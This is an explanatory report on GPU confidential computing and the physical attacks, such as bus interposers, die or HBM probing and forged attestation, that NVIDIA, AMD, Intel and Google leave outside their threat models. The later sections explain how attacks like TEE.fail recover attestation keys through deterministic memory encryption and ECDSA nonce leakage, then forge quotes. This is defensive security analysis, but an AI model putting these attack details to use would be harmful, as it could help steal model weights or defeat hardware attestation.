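# Physical attacks that GPU confidential computing does not defend against

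## What does GPU confidential computing protect, and where does data remain readable?

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep code and data secret from whoever operates the computer that processes them. Ordinary encryption protects files on a disk and messages crossing a network, but a processor has to decrypt data before it can compute on them, and the machine's administrator can then normally read everything. Confidential computing instead processes the data in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates from the operator. CPU makers built TEEs first. NVIDIA, which sells most of the world's AI accelerators (chips such as GPUs, with their attached memory, that train and run AI models), later added support to its H100 and opened early access in July 2023. NVIDIA says the H100 was the first GPU to support confidential computing.

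An AI company's most valuable data are its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Developers still put weights on other companies' servers because they need more machines than they have themselves. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) points out that a finished model then stays unchanged for long periods in the memory of rented accelerators, under operators the developer cannot audit.

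Such an operator can also open the case, remove parts and attach instruments to the wiring. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists probes on the connections between components among the threats that the company's confidential computing addresses, and sophisticated physical attacks among those it does not. This division roughly matches where the data is encrypted. The weights are encrypted on most of the wiring that a technician can reach with the case open, but they are plaintext inside the GPU's package.

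### The hardware, from the rack inward

AI servers are mounted in racks, and in NVIDIA's newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, a whole rack works as one machine. According to NVIDIA's June 2026 datasheet, it holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs on cable-free trays, and NVLink, the company's fast network between GPUs, connects all 72 GPUs. Staff can swap the network trays while the rack is running, so people routinely handle these machines. Earlier installations commonly consist of separate servers, each with eight GPUs and two CPUs.

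The server's CPU runs the operating system and sends work to the GPUs. Its memory sits on modules that plug into the circuit board, so data travels between CPU and memory over exposed wires on the board. In an eight-GPU server, the CPU connects to the GPUs over PCIe, the standard bus for expansion devices. In the Vera Rubin rack, each CPU connects to its two GPUs over NVLink-C2C, a faster link designed by NVIDIA.

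The GPU is a closed package that contains the die, which is the piece of silicon that does the computing, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) chips beside it. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of HBM. A silicon interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring, lies beneath the die and the stacks and carries signals between them.

The word "interposer" can be confusing because it has two meanings in this field. A silicon interposer is a normal part of the product, while a bus interposer is an attacker's device that sits between two components, such as a memory module and its socket, and reads or alters the signals passing through. When Nertney and Mandakolathur describe protection against interposers as a design goal, they mean bus interposers on PCIe and on the CPU's memory bus.

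The die also contains several small control processors, about which NVIDIA publishes little. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out their roles by intercepting the traffic between NVIDIA's drivers and an H100 and comparing it with the company's patents. The GPU System Processor manages the chip and negotiates keys with the CPU side. A security processor, SEC2, appears to switch the GPU into confidential mode and produce its proof of identity. Copy engines encrypt or decrypt data as they move it in and out of GPU memory. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret Device Identity Key, unique to each chip, into fuses that nobody can change afterwards. This key and the boot code, which is also fixed, form the GPU's root of trust, the on-chip component on which all later security checks depend.

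### How a GPU proves what it is

Attestation lets the owner of model weights check, before sending them, that the remote chip is a genuine NVIDIA GPU running unmodified firmware with confidential mode switched on. The chip provides a signed statement of its identity, software and settings.

In Gu and colleagues' reconstruction, the procedure starts at power-on, when the root of trust checks NVIDIA's signature on the first piece of firmware. Each piece then checks the next. The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of that firmware, which are short cryptographic hashes that change if even one bit of the firmware changes, to derive a second key, the Attestation Key. It signs a certificate for this key with the Device Identity Key. Further certificates link the Device Identity Key to NVIDIA's root certificate, making a chain of five.

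The GPU then signs a report of 64 measurement records with the Attestation Key. A verifier on the owner's side checks the certificate chain, queries an NVIDIA server to find out whether the company has revoked any of the certificates, and compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes for each driver and firmware version. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a tampered driver cannot substitute a false one.

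A passing attestation report is good evidence about the chip and its software. But its hashes cover firmware and configuration, so they don't show where the server is or what someone has attached to its circuit board. The scheme also depends on one fused key staying secret. Anyone who extracted that key could sign a convincing report for their own machine.

### The path of the weights

The model's weights are stored on disk, encrypted with a key that belongs to the model's owner. They are first loaded into a confidential virtual machine (CVM), whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host software. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes how the CVM gets the key for models that run in containers. A key broker, which is a server outside the rented machine, holds the key. An agent in the CVM collects signed evidence from the CPU and the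 GPU and sends it to the broker, which has an attestation service check it. For the GPU evidence, this service can use a verifier that NVIDIA runs. If everything matches, the broker returns a token, which the agent exchanges for the key. The CVM then decrypts the weights inside its own memory, so the operator of the rented machine has the encrypted file but never the key.

A second key protects the CVM's memory. Gu and colleagues describe how the CPU gives each CVM its own temporary key, which an encryption engine in the CPU's memory controller uses to encrypt data going to the memory modules and decrypt data coming back. The key stays in the CPU, where the hypervisor (the host software that runs virtual machines) cannot reach it, and the CPU destroys it when the CVM shuts down. The weights are therefore encrypted in the memory modules and on the wires leading to them, but they are plaintext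 within the CPU, which has to read them to prepare them for the GPU.

The CPU blocks the GPU from accessing the CVM's private memory, so the weights pass through a bounce buffer, a region of ordinary memory that the CVM shares with the GPU and the host. The NVIDIA driver in the CVM encrypts a block of weights and writes the ciphertext to the buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks it and decrypts it.

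This leg uses a third kind of key, the session key, which only the CVM and the GPU hold. When the driver starts the GPU, the two run a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets them agree on a shared secret over a line that others can overhear. They then derive separate keys for separate channels from that secret. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100, of which 32 belong to the copy engines, with different keys for each direction.

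AES-GCM with 256-bit keys encrypts data on the PCIe link. Each message gets a new initialization vector, a number that both ends advance in step, so the same block of weights sent twice produces two different ciphertexts. If an attacker records a message and sends it again, decryption fails because the receiver's counter has advanced. The link therefore has freshness, the guarantee that the receiver gets the latest data rather than a replayed copy. An authentication tag on every message also lets the receiver detect any alteration.

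Without this encryption, an attacker could steal a model from PCIe traffic. Jain and colleagues cite Hermes, an earlier attack that rebuilt a neural network without loss from PCIe packets alone. Confidential mode hides the contents of the traffic but leaves some metadata exposed. Gu and colleagues intercepted the commands that the driver sends to the GPU System Processor, decoded 1,588 types, and found that only the payloads were encrypted. Most of the metadata was readable in the shared buffer, where a hostile host could follow each command's progress and edit pointers to reorder, repeat or drop some commands. They also timed 4,394 memory transfers and found that large ones took measurably longer, so timing reveals something about size. None of this exposes weights. However, applications ordinarily load their weights through CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, and Gu and colleagues could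 not assess that path because the CUDA runtime is closed-source.

Bounce buffers slow transfers because every block must be copied an extra time. Their successor combines two standards. TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) lets a CVM check a device and then admit it to its trusted area, so the GPU can read private memory directly. With IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption), the hardware at both ends of the PCIe link encrypts everything that crosses it. The CPU, the GPU and any switch between them must all support the scheme. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it in one place as an option for Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper, and in another as a future feature. NVIDIA lists the bounce-buffer mode as generally available for a single Blackwell B200 in its release notes.

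### Plaintext in HBM

The copy engine writes the decrypted weights into the Compute Protected Region, the part of GPU memory that confidential mode isolates. The GPU blocks the host from accessing this region over PCIe. Compute engines working in the region cannot access memory outside it, and copy engines encrypt any data they move out. The isolation appears strong from the host's side. Gu and colleagues read the entire 16-megabyte window through which an H100 exposes its control registers to the host, and with confidential mode on, 99.78% of the reads returned zero. They also found 1,042 fields that still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented the purpose of these fields.

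The weights are in plaintext in GPU memory. According to Jain and colleagues, the hardware on Hopper and Blackwell controls who may read HBM but does not encrypt the memory cells. Gu and colleagues write that code and data "must ultimately be in plaintext" in GPU memory for the GPU to work on them. This is true of the present design, but other designs are possible, since CPUs routinely work from encrypted memory by decrypting data in the memory controller. GPU designers have so far judged that doing the same would slow GPUs too much.

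Access control logic on the GPU die restricts only requests that pass through the die. Signals between the die and the HBM stacks cross the silicon interposer unencrypted, and the memory cells store the weights unencrypted. An attacker who managed to tap either would bypass access control. The obstacles are the package's dense wiring and the high risk of ruining the chip when opening it.

The weights also stay exposed in HBM for a long time. Jain and colleagues describe how a server loads them once at startup, reads them for every request and never modifies them. Common software frameworks lay the weights out in large contiguous blocks and in a predictable order, so a raw copy of the memory would be fairly easy to interpret even without the software's records of where each part is stored.

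### The GPU's reliance on the CPU

NVIDIA's design for virtual machines requires a CPU with its own TEE, either Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). For AMD, NVIDIA recommends SEV-SNP, the later version with integrity protection. The CVM has the weights before the GPU does, runs the driver that holds the session keys, and is where a local verifier decides whether to accept the GPU's attestation report. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the CVM also undermines the GPU's protection. An attacker could therefore succeed without touching the GPU, and the CPU's memory modules, unlike HBM, can be removed by hand.

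NVIDIA's newer Confidential Bare Metal option does not use a virtual machine. It launched in October 2026 and lets developers of frontier models run on dedicated servers in other companies' data centers, according to 界面新闻's Chinese-language report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). In its documentation, NVIDIA treats the tenant's own host software and administrators as trusted and places the infrastructure owner, who has physical possession of the server, outside the trust boundary.

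These protections apply only when enabled. Jain and colleagues state, without giving a figure, that most inference (running trained models) goes without them, and attribute this to added delays of roughly 10 to 20%. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of unprotected performance.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin compared

The largest change in protection from Hopper to Blackwell is that Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, for up to eight GPUs. A model too big for one GPU is split over several, which constantly exchange intermediate results over NVLink. On Hopper, confidential computing with more than one GPU uses Protected PCIe, a mode that assigns all eight GPUs in a server to a single CVM and leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext. Jain and colleagues describe NVLink as encrypted on both generations, but NVIDIA's white paper explicitly states the exception for Hopper.

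| Generation | CPU memory | PCIe | NVLink | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers | Plaintext | Plaintext, access-controlled |
| Blackwell | Encrypted by the CPU | Encrypted, through bounce buffers or TDISP with IDE | Encrypted | Plaintext, access-controlled |
| Vera Rubin | Inside the TEE; encryption not stated | Not stated | Inside the TEE; encryption not spelled out | Not stated |

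The entries for Vera Rubin are vaguer because NVIDIA's documents are. In the datasheet, NVIDIA promises a single TEE across all 72 GPUs, all 36 CPUs and the NVLink fabric that connects them. Neither the datasheet nor the product page specifies whether the rack encrypts its HBM4, the CPUs' memory or the NVLink-C2C link. On its confidential computing page, NVIDIA writes that the rack "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states", which could describe either access control or encryption. The same page includes a general claim that confidential computing "encrypts and protects data during execution", but that claim also covers Hopper and Blackwell, where HBM is in plaintext, so it doesn't establish what Rubin encrypts.

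VentureBeat reported that NVIDIA's Rubin rack "encrypts every bus", which, taken literally, would include the connection between the GPU die and its HBM. NVIDIA's datasheet does not claim this. If NVIDIA had encrypted HBM at the 22 terabytes per second it quotes for each Rubin GPU, it would have good reason to advertise it, so the cautious assumption is that weights are in plaintext there as well.

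## Which physical attacks do vendors exclude, and why?

A threat model is a designer's statement of which attackers and attacks a system should withstand. When researchers break a product by a method outside its threat model, the vendor can acknowledge the result and decline to issue a fix. AMD and Intel did so in October 2025, after researchers read protected data off the memory bus of running servers. NVIDIA's threat model nominally covers that attack, but its GPUs rely on AMD's and Intel's CPUs for protection against it.

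### NVIDIA's undefined line

*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) contains the first list of which attacks are in and out of scope for NVIDIA's GPUs. The attacks in scope are software attacks, "basic physical attacks", cryptographic attacks, and the rollback or replay of old software and data. "Sophisticated physical attacks" and denial of service are out of scope. Nertney and Mandakolathur kept the list for Blackwell in August 2025. Neither paper defines "basic" or "sophisticated".

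Judging by the examples, "basic" seems to mean attacks through connectors and ports with ordinary laboratory equipment. Both papers set the goal of stopping bus interposers on PCIe and on DDR, the memory bus of server CPUs. Both also mention PCIe analyzers, recording instruments that engineers routinely use to debug new chips. In confidential mode, NVIDIA disables JTAG, a hardware debugging port, and limits what the server's remote-management controller can learn about the GPU to basic health information. When an administrator switches the mode on or off, the GPU locks its memory until it has erased the contents, which defeats a cold boot attack (reading what remains in memory after a restart).

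Gu and colleagues describe a similar boundary. In their account, the threat model includes attackers who reflash the GPU's firmware or remove the card from its slot, but excludes those who open the package to probe the internal wiring or the HBM. This interpretation is sensible, but it is their own and does not bind NVIDIA.

The 2025 revision also changed a passage about NVLink. In 2023, Nertney named PCIe and NVLink as connections that an attacker might tap, and wrote that encryption engines covered every path in and out of the GPU. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention only PCIe in the revised passage, and state elsewhere that NVLink traffic on Hopper is unencrypted. An early H100 customer could reasonably have concluded from the 2023 version that encryption protected NVLink from tapping, although Nertney warned that early releases might not support every claim.

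The DDR half of the goal is a bigger problem. The GPU does not protect the CPU's memory, and both papers leave that job to "facilities provided by the CPU vendors", but the vendors do not take full responsibility for it.

### AMD and Intel on the memory bus

AMD's white paper on SEV-SNP (AMD, 2020) sets out the threat model in a table, and two of the listed threats involve physical access. One is offline analysis of memory chips, such as a cold boot attack, which AMD says its encryption can block. The other is active corruption, in which an attacker manipulates the DDR bus while the virtual machine is running. AMD excludes this because such attacks are "very complex and require a significant level of local access and resources". The table has no row for an attacker who passively records traffic on the memory bus of a running machine.

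Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue recorded the memory bus in TEE.fail, an attack on DDR5 memory that they published in October 2025. AMD accepts in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that the attack compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data at runtime. It plans no mitigations because "physical vector attacks are out of scope", and it cites the 2020 table. That claim is broader than the table, which treats one physical attack as blocked and excludes another that concerns corruption. AMD had already responded to another group in the same way in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. That group's attack required administrator privileges and access to the motherboard, and AMD conceded a potential loss of both confidentiality and integrity.

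Intel had already placed two interposer attacks on older DDR4 systems, WireTap and Battering RAM, outside its scope. The TEE.fail attack reached Intel's fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. In its statement *TEE.fail* (2025), published the same day as AMD's bulletin on the attack, Intel wrote that its position had not changed.

Intel has since been the most exact of the three about what its protection is worth. In a paper that it first released in November 2025 and revised the following April, Intel (2026) rates its memory protection separately against software and physical attackers, in two modes. Logical Integrity relies on access checks, and Cryptographic Integrity adds a short authentication code to each 64-byte line of memory. Against software, Intel promises confidentiality, integrity and protection from replay in both modes. Its ratings against physical attackers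 are much lower:

| Protection against physical attack | Logical Integrity | Cryptographic Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | No | Partial |
| Replay | No | No |

"Partial" confidentiality means that the encryption protects against someone who sees the ciphertext once, for instance after a cold boot, but not against someone who watches the memory change. This is because Intel's encryption is deterministic, so the same data written to the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

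NVIDIA describes its goals as aligned with the charter of the Confidential Computing Consortium, the Linux Foundation industry body to which the large hardware and software vendors belong. In the definition that Nertney and Mandakolathur quote, the Consortium promises environments that "prevent unauthorized access or modification of applications and data while in use". The definition does not mention physical attacks, so a customer who read only the definition would have no reason to expect it to exclude attacks with an interposer.

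### Google's TPUs and AMD's accelerators

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and runs them in its own data centers, so its physical attacker is an intruder or an employee rather than the data center operator. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes Google's service for processing private data from users' phones. In it, Google claims that its "hardened TPU platform" offers security comparable to a typical TEE. It says the machines are "hardened against physical exfiltration of data" and credits memory encryption and limits on which memory a device may access. It does not specify whether the encryption covers the TPU's HBM, and it names no class of physical attack. Google also relies on the physical security of its data centers, which it says keeps malicious attackers out. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* adds that the company's Titan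 security chips are tamper-resistant and that its custom motherboards protect against physical attacks, but does not list which ones.

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review its Private AI Compute service. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, found that the service protects strongly against a rogue administrator but not against Google acting "as a whole organization". They argue that this limit is unavoidable because whoever designs and builds the hardware can always add a hidden channel for extracting data. Alternatives such as computing on data that stays encrypted throughout are far too slow for AI models.

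AMD appears not to have published a threat model for its accelerators. Futurum Group's *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* lists secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs among the features of the MI400 series, and AMD's brochure for the Helios rack advertises "secure multi-tenancy". The encrypted links suggest that AMD has considered someone tapping them, but a feature list commits AMD to much less than a statement of which attacks are in scope would.

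### The exclusions side by side

France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, distinguishes four attackers in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025): another tenant on the same machine, a malicious administrator, a physical attacker, and the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain. ANSSI finds that hardware vendors explicitly exclude physical attacks, and that the technology also assumes an uncompromised manufacturer and supply chain.

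Several of the Intel entries in the table below are based on that finding, because Intel's own paper covers only memory. For AMD's CPUs, the entries on die probing, fault injection and side channels are based on the company's blanket statement of October 2025. Fault injection means disturbing a chip's voltage, clock or surroundings to cause an error that an attacker can use, and physical side channels are leaks through power use, electromagnetic emission or heat. NVIDIA's exclusion of HBM and die probing is based on Gu and colleagues' interpretation. The table omits AMD's accelerators, for which every entry would be "unclear".

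| Attack | NVIDIA GPUs | AMD CPUs (SEV-SNP) | Intel CPUs (SGX, TDX) | Google TPU platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold boot | Included | Included | Included | Unclear |
| Bus interposer | Included for PCIe and DDR, but the CPU vendors exclude DDR | Excluded on the live memory bus | Excluded on the live memory bus | Unclear |
| HBM probing | Excluded | Not applicable | Not applicable | Unclear |
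| Die probing | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Unclear |
| Fault injection | Unclear | Excluded | Excluded | Unclear |
| Physical side channels | Unclear | Excluded | Excluded | Unclear |
| Supply-chain tampering | Altered firmware included, added hardware unclear | Excluded | Excluded | Google itself excluded, others unclear |

Two of the NVIDIA entries need explaining. Nertney and Mandakolathur's passage headed "Side-Channel Attacks" covers the management controller and the debugging port, and another passage covers performance counters. Neither mentions power or electromagnetic leakage. The two authors also write that vendors' supply-chain checks give customers confidence that they could detect whether anyone had "meaningfully modified" the hardware in transit. Attestation makes this claim convincing for altered firmware, but it would not reveal an extra component on the circuit board.

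### Do the reasons hold up?

NVIDIA's two papers give no reason for excluding sophisticated attacks, and AMD's gives one sentence of explanation. Most of the justification for the exclusions comes from researchers or from the engineering.

AMD still excludes attacks on a live memory bus, but its stated reason, that they are too complex and require too many resources, no longer applies. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a description of TEE.fail as a "low-cost, low-complexity attack" that takes three minutes and uses a small device placed between a memory module and its slot. The attacker must also control the operating system's kernel, but a hostile cloud operator already does.

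Difficulty is a better reason to exclude attacks on the GPU package, since an attacker who opens one is likely to ruin the chip. That loss would deter someone with a single GPU, but it matters less to the operator of a large data center, who has thousands of identical GPUs and may have the same weights loaded on many of them.

Performance limits how strongly vendors can encrypt memory, as with SGX, Intel's first TEE. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes an explanation that early versions of SGX protected at most 256 megabytes, little enough to use stronger, probabilistic encryption, in which the same data does not keep producing the same ciphertext. Server chips must often encrypt terabytes, and the stronger method seriously slows them at that size. ANSSI notes that Intel also gave up memory integrity in the second version of SGX for speed and more flexible use of memory.

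Intel's Cryptographic Integrity mode restores some of this protection but leaves memory less able to recover from ordinary faults. It stores authentication codes in space that would otherwise hold error-correcting codes, so they use no extra bandwidth. GPU memory has far higher bandwidth. VentureBeat reports about 8 terabytes per second to HBM for each Blackwell GPU, so Rubin's 22 terabytes per second would require an encryption engine almost three times as fast one generation later. These constraints justify leaving strong encryption off by default, but they are a weaker argument against offering it as an option to customers who would accept slower memory. Intel already lets platforms choose between two modes.

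Another reason is that vendors cannot repair chips they have already sold. Intel's encryption engine sits directly in the data path to memory, and a microcode update (a patch to the processor's internal instructions) cannot rebuild it. As a partial software defense, Intel suggests that programmers mix random values into predictable data, but it concedes that doing this once only enlarges the set of ciphertexts an attacker has to catalogue. The values would have to change with every write, which takes up more memory. So it is understandable that neither company offered a patch in 2025. But the difficulty of repairing old chips does not explain why new designs keep the exclusion. AMD documented it in January 2020, more than five years before TEE.fail, and in April 2026 Intel still rated its protection against physical replay as "No" in both modes.

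Vendors can also assume that cloud companies guard their buildings. Google states this assumption openly, and it is coherent for Google, which is protecting its own machines. The assumption fails when the operator is a potential attacker, as under NVIDIA's Confidential Bare Metal option, where the untrusted infrastructure owner also employs the guards.

Even honest guards at the right building may not be enough, because an attacker could extract an attestation key from a machine at home. Keysight (2025) explains that a key stolen from one SGX processor compromises only that processor's identity, but that a remote verifier cannot tell when a stolen key has signed the evidence. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* attributes the gap to three things that people often conflate, namely confidential execution, attestation of the software, and proof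 of who has physical custody of the machine. Ordinary attestation does not cover custody, so it does not verify that the machine is in a guarded building.

A final possible reason is that most customers care mainly about software attacks. AMD's 2020 paper describes cloud customers who want to keep their data from the cloud administrator and limit their exposure to bugs in the provider's infrastructure. The first versions of SEV even assumed a hypervisor that was "benign but vulnerable". VentureBeat cites an IBM report in which 13% of organizations had suffered breaches of AI models or applications, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls. This is fair evidence that ordinary failures cause most breaches, though a survey can only count breaches that the victims noticed. It is weak evidence about the risks to a developer whose weights a foreign intelligence service wants, and vendors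 now market to such developers. The same VentureBeat article presents NVIDIA's Rubin rack as an answer to "nation-state adversaries" and does not mention that sophisticated physical attacks are out of scope.

### Is the exclusion reasonable?

Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, accepts that the interposer attacks need physical access, but says this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". This is a strong argument, because the operator has physical access to every server, and a cloud customer who trusted the operator would have much less need for the product. If the threat model excludes physical access, the product protects against the operator's software and remote administrators, but not against the operator.

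ANSSI reaches a similar conclusion in more detail. It notes that commercial providers often present confidential computing as making a remote machine as safe as a local one, which would imply resistance to physical attacks, but that hardware vendors explicitly exclude such attacks. It advises customers who fear targeted attacks by their cloud provider to choose a provider they trust or to use their own hardware with physical protection. ANSSI published this four weeks before TEE.fail, so it did not base its judgment on that result.

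The complaint about marketing also applies to the chipmakers. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports that all three chipmakers emphasize that TEEs suit servers at the edge of a network, which are often in remote places where physical access is a leading threat. Many companies that use TEEs also make wrong, misleading or unclear public claims about the protection. HD Moore, the founder of the security company runZero, told the publication that buyers of on-premise systems may not realize that physical attacks are out of scope, and that vendors keep selling the features for uses in which researchers repeatedly break them.

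The vendors published their exclusions in white papers, but NVIDIA's wording is hard to interpret. A careful reader of NVIDIA's documents would conclude that interposers on DDR cannot leak data, and would have to read AMD's or Intel's to discover that they can. NVIDIA could easily answer this part of the criticism by defining "sophisticated" and stating that its DDR goal is only as good as the CPU's protection.

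Defenders reply that an imperfect barrier still makes attacks harder. Rob Stubbs, commenting under Schneier's post, argues that the main benefits of TEEs are protection from malicious code on the same machine and proof of what is running. He thinks full physical protection would need the anti-tamper mechanisms found in hardware security modules. ANSSI, though critical, recommends turning on confidential virtual machines wherever they are available and calls them a net benefit in most cases. To attack one, an administrator needs either a software flaw or physical access to the right server, and an employee who has to open a case in a monitored building takes a much greater risk than one typing at a desk.

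This argument works well against a rogue employee but poorly against the operator, which faces no such risk in its own building. It also assumes that physical attacks do not scale because someone has to visit each machine. A stolen attestation key undermines that assumption unless the customer also checks which machines it is talking to.

In *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, Apple describes moving some of its AI processing to Google Cloud, on servers with NVIDIA GPUs and Intel CPUs in confidential mode. Apple writes that it does not rely on confidential computing alone against attacks that use privileged access outside the virtual machine. It keeps an append-only ledger of all the hardware in the system. Where a compromised component could leak user data, it requires attestation from at least two roots of trust made by independent vendors. A machine that an attacker had bought and broken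 would not be in the ledger, so its stolen key should not work in Apple's system. The announcement does not describe a defense against someone who attaches probes to a machine in the ledger.

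## How do bus interposers break the CPU side, and what does that do to the GPU?

The CPU encrypts everything that a CVM writes to its memory modules, so an interposer on the memory bus captures only ciphertext. But in 2025, researchers used interposers to extract the keys that Intel processors use to prove their identity. They did not attack any GPU, but one team used a stolen Intel key to pass NVIDIA's attestation check while its workload ran on a machine without any protection.

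### What equal ciphertexts reveal

Intel's and AMD's server CPUs encrypt memory with AES, a standard cipher that works on 16-byte blocks, in XTS or XEX mode. The ciphertext depends only on the key, the data and its physical address. The same data therefore encrypts differently at different addresses, but writing it to the same address again produces the same ciphertext. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls this deterministic encryption a major root cause of the interposer attacks.

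An observer who sees the same ciphertext twice at one address learns that the same data was written both times, but not what the data is. That is enough when the data can take only a few values. Suppose a program writes the digits of a secret code to one address, each padded to fill a block. At most ten different ciphertexts can appear there. Anyone who once gets the program to write known digits can label all ten, then read codes off the bus without the encryption key. Intel describes this method as a dictionary that translates ciphertext to plaintext for low-entropy data, meaning data with few likely values. The dictionary is useless for data that varies freely, because a 16-byte block has 2^128 possible contents.

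Intel's early SGX processors used probabilistic encryption, which did not have this weakness. Sakurai notes that Intel has discontinued that version, and the conference poster *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) calls the server version a step back.

*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019) describes Membuster, an attack on the older design that recorded addresses instead of data. CPUs send addresses to memory unencrypted, and the order in which a program visits them can reveal what it is working on. Intel acknowledged that the attack was valid, but defenders of TEEs said it mattered little in practice because the equipment was so expensive. Chuang and colleagues cite the 2019 paper's figure of about $170,000 and say that it vastly overestimates the cost.

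### From a repeated ciphertext to a private key

Intel's processors sign their attestation evidence with ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme based on elliptic curves. The signer holds a private key d. For each signature the signer also picks a secret number k, uses it once and discards it. The other values are public. The number n is a large prime that belongs to the curve, z comes from hashing the message, and the signer calculates r from k by a curve operation that nobody knows how to reverse efficiently. The signer then computes

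s = (z + r·d) / k mod n

and publishes r and s as the signature. "Mod n" means that only the remainder after division by n counts, and dividing by k means multiplying by the number whose product with k leaves a remainder of 1.

This equation has two unknowns, d and k, so the signature alone gives away neither. Anyone who learns k can rearrange it:

d = (s·k − z) / r mod n

If n = 23, z = 9, r = 5 and s = 11, an attacker who learns that k = 4 can compute s·k = 44 and subtract z to get 35. Dividing by r gives the private key, 35 / 5 = 7. This key satisfies the signing equation, since (9 + 5·7) / 4 = 11, which is s.

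A wrong k also gives a d that satisfies the signing equation. For example, k = 6 gives d = 16. The attacker therefore has to test each guess against the public key. This takes moments when n is 23 but is infeasible when n has 256 bits, so the scheme is safe as long as k stays secret.

Deterministic encryption exposes k during the calculation of r. The signing software has to multiply a fixed point on the curve by k. To save time, it fills a table with small multiples of that point, then fetches the matching entry for each group of a few bits in k. With groups of four bits, for example, the table has 16 entries, and a 256-bit k takes 64 lookups. The software puts each fetched entry into a temporary variable in memory, where the entry can have only 16 possible values.

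Chuang and colleagues built a dictionary of the ciphertexts for the table entries, then watched the temporary variable on the bus and matched each value to its entry. Each match gave them the next few bits of k, and one signing operation was enough to recover an Intel attestation key. Careful programmers make such code "constant-time", meaning that neither its running time nor the addresses it accesses depend on k. This does not stop the attack, because the stored values still reveal k. The same researchers also extracted signing keys from a constant-time implementation in the widely used OpenSSL cryptographic library.

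### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Three interposer attacks appeared in 2025. Two use passive devices, which only record, while Battering RAM uses an active device that changes the signals between the CPU and memory.

| Attack | Protection attacked | Memory | Device | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Passive | Under $1,000 | Signing key extracted, SGX attestation forged |
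| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | DDR4 | Active | Under €50 | Secrets read from protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Passive | Under $1,000 | Intel key extracted, SGX and TDX attestation forged; signing keys taken from an AMD CVM |

WireTap came first, on September 30, from the group that later published TEE.fail. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the attack obtained a signing key in under 45 minutes. The researchers could then forge SGX quotes (Intel's signed attestation reports) that Intel's own verification library accepted. They demonstrated the attack against four blockchain networks whose members use attestation to prove they can be trusted. They used a forged quote to join the test network of one of these, Secret Network, and received the seed that its members share.

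Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, an attack that uses a device to make several memory addresses lead to the same physical location. A CPU controls access to memory by address, so data it protects at one address becomes reachable through another. An attacker who can write through the second address can also restore old ciphertext, which the CPU will decrypt because server memory encryption does not check whether ciphertext is current. Firmware can look for duplicate addresses when a machine starts, but *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that this low-cost DDR4 interposer evaded the static check by creating duplicates dynamically.

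In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extended the attack to current servers with fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors, and they believe theirs is the first attack of this type on DDR5. They needed control of the operating system's kernel as well as physical access. Intel's protections switch on only with at least eight memory modules, or 16 DDR5 channels, but the team's equipment could watch only one channel. Kernel control let them steer the data they wanted onto that channel and synchronize the protected program with the recording. Getting that control is a serious extra obstacle for an intruder in a data center, but not for someone attacking their own server.

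The time needed for the attack is less certain than its cost. The forum post on physical integrity gives about 15 minutes, while the description that Schneier quotes gives three, though the two figures may well measure different stages of the attack. Neither would much hinder an attacker who owns the machine.

On Intel systems, the team extracted the Provisioning Certification Key, which certifies the keys that sign SGX and TDX quotes. It belongs to a small Intel-signed program that both SGX and TDX attestation depend on. The team used the key to certify their own signing keys, which let them sign any SGX or TDX quote on any computer, without a TEE. One forged TDX quote contained nonsensical measurements and still verified as "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level, so a customer could not have excluded the attackers by requiring fully patched machines.

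Two further results show the limits of the obvious fixes. Hardening only the attestation program would not have protected Secret Network's software, because the researchers skipped attestation and extracted a node's private key from its protected memory, which gave them the network's master key. On AMD's Zen 5, they also defeated Ciphertext Hiding, which AMD had added after earlier attacks. The feature stops a hostile hypervisor from reading a CVM's encrypted memory, but the ciphertext still crosses the bus, where an interposer can capture it.

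According to the forum post, the targets included a non-production instance of BuilderNet (an Ethereum service) and another project's test network. The researchers showed that the method works against real software, but nobody has documented a theft that used it.

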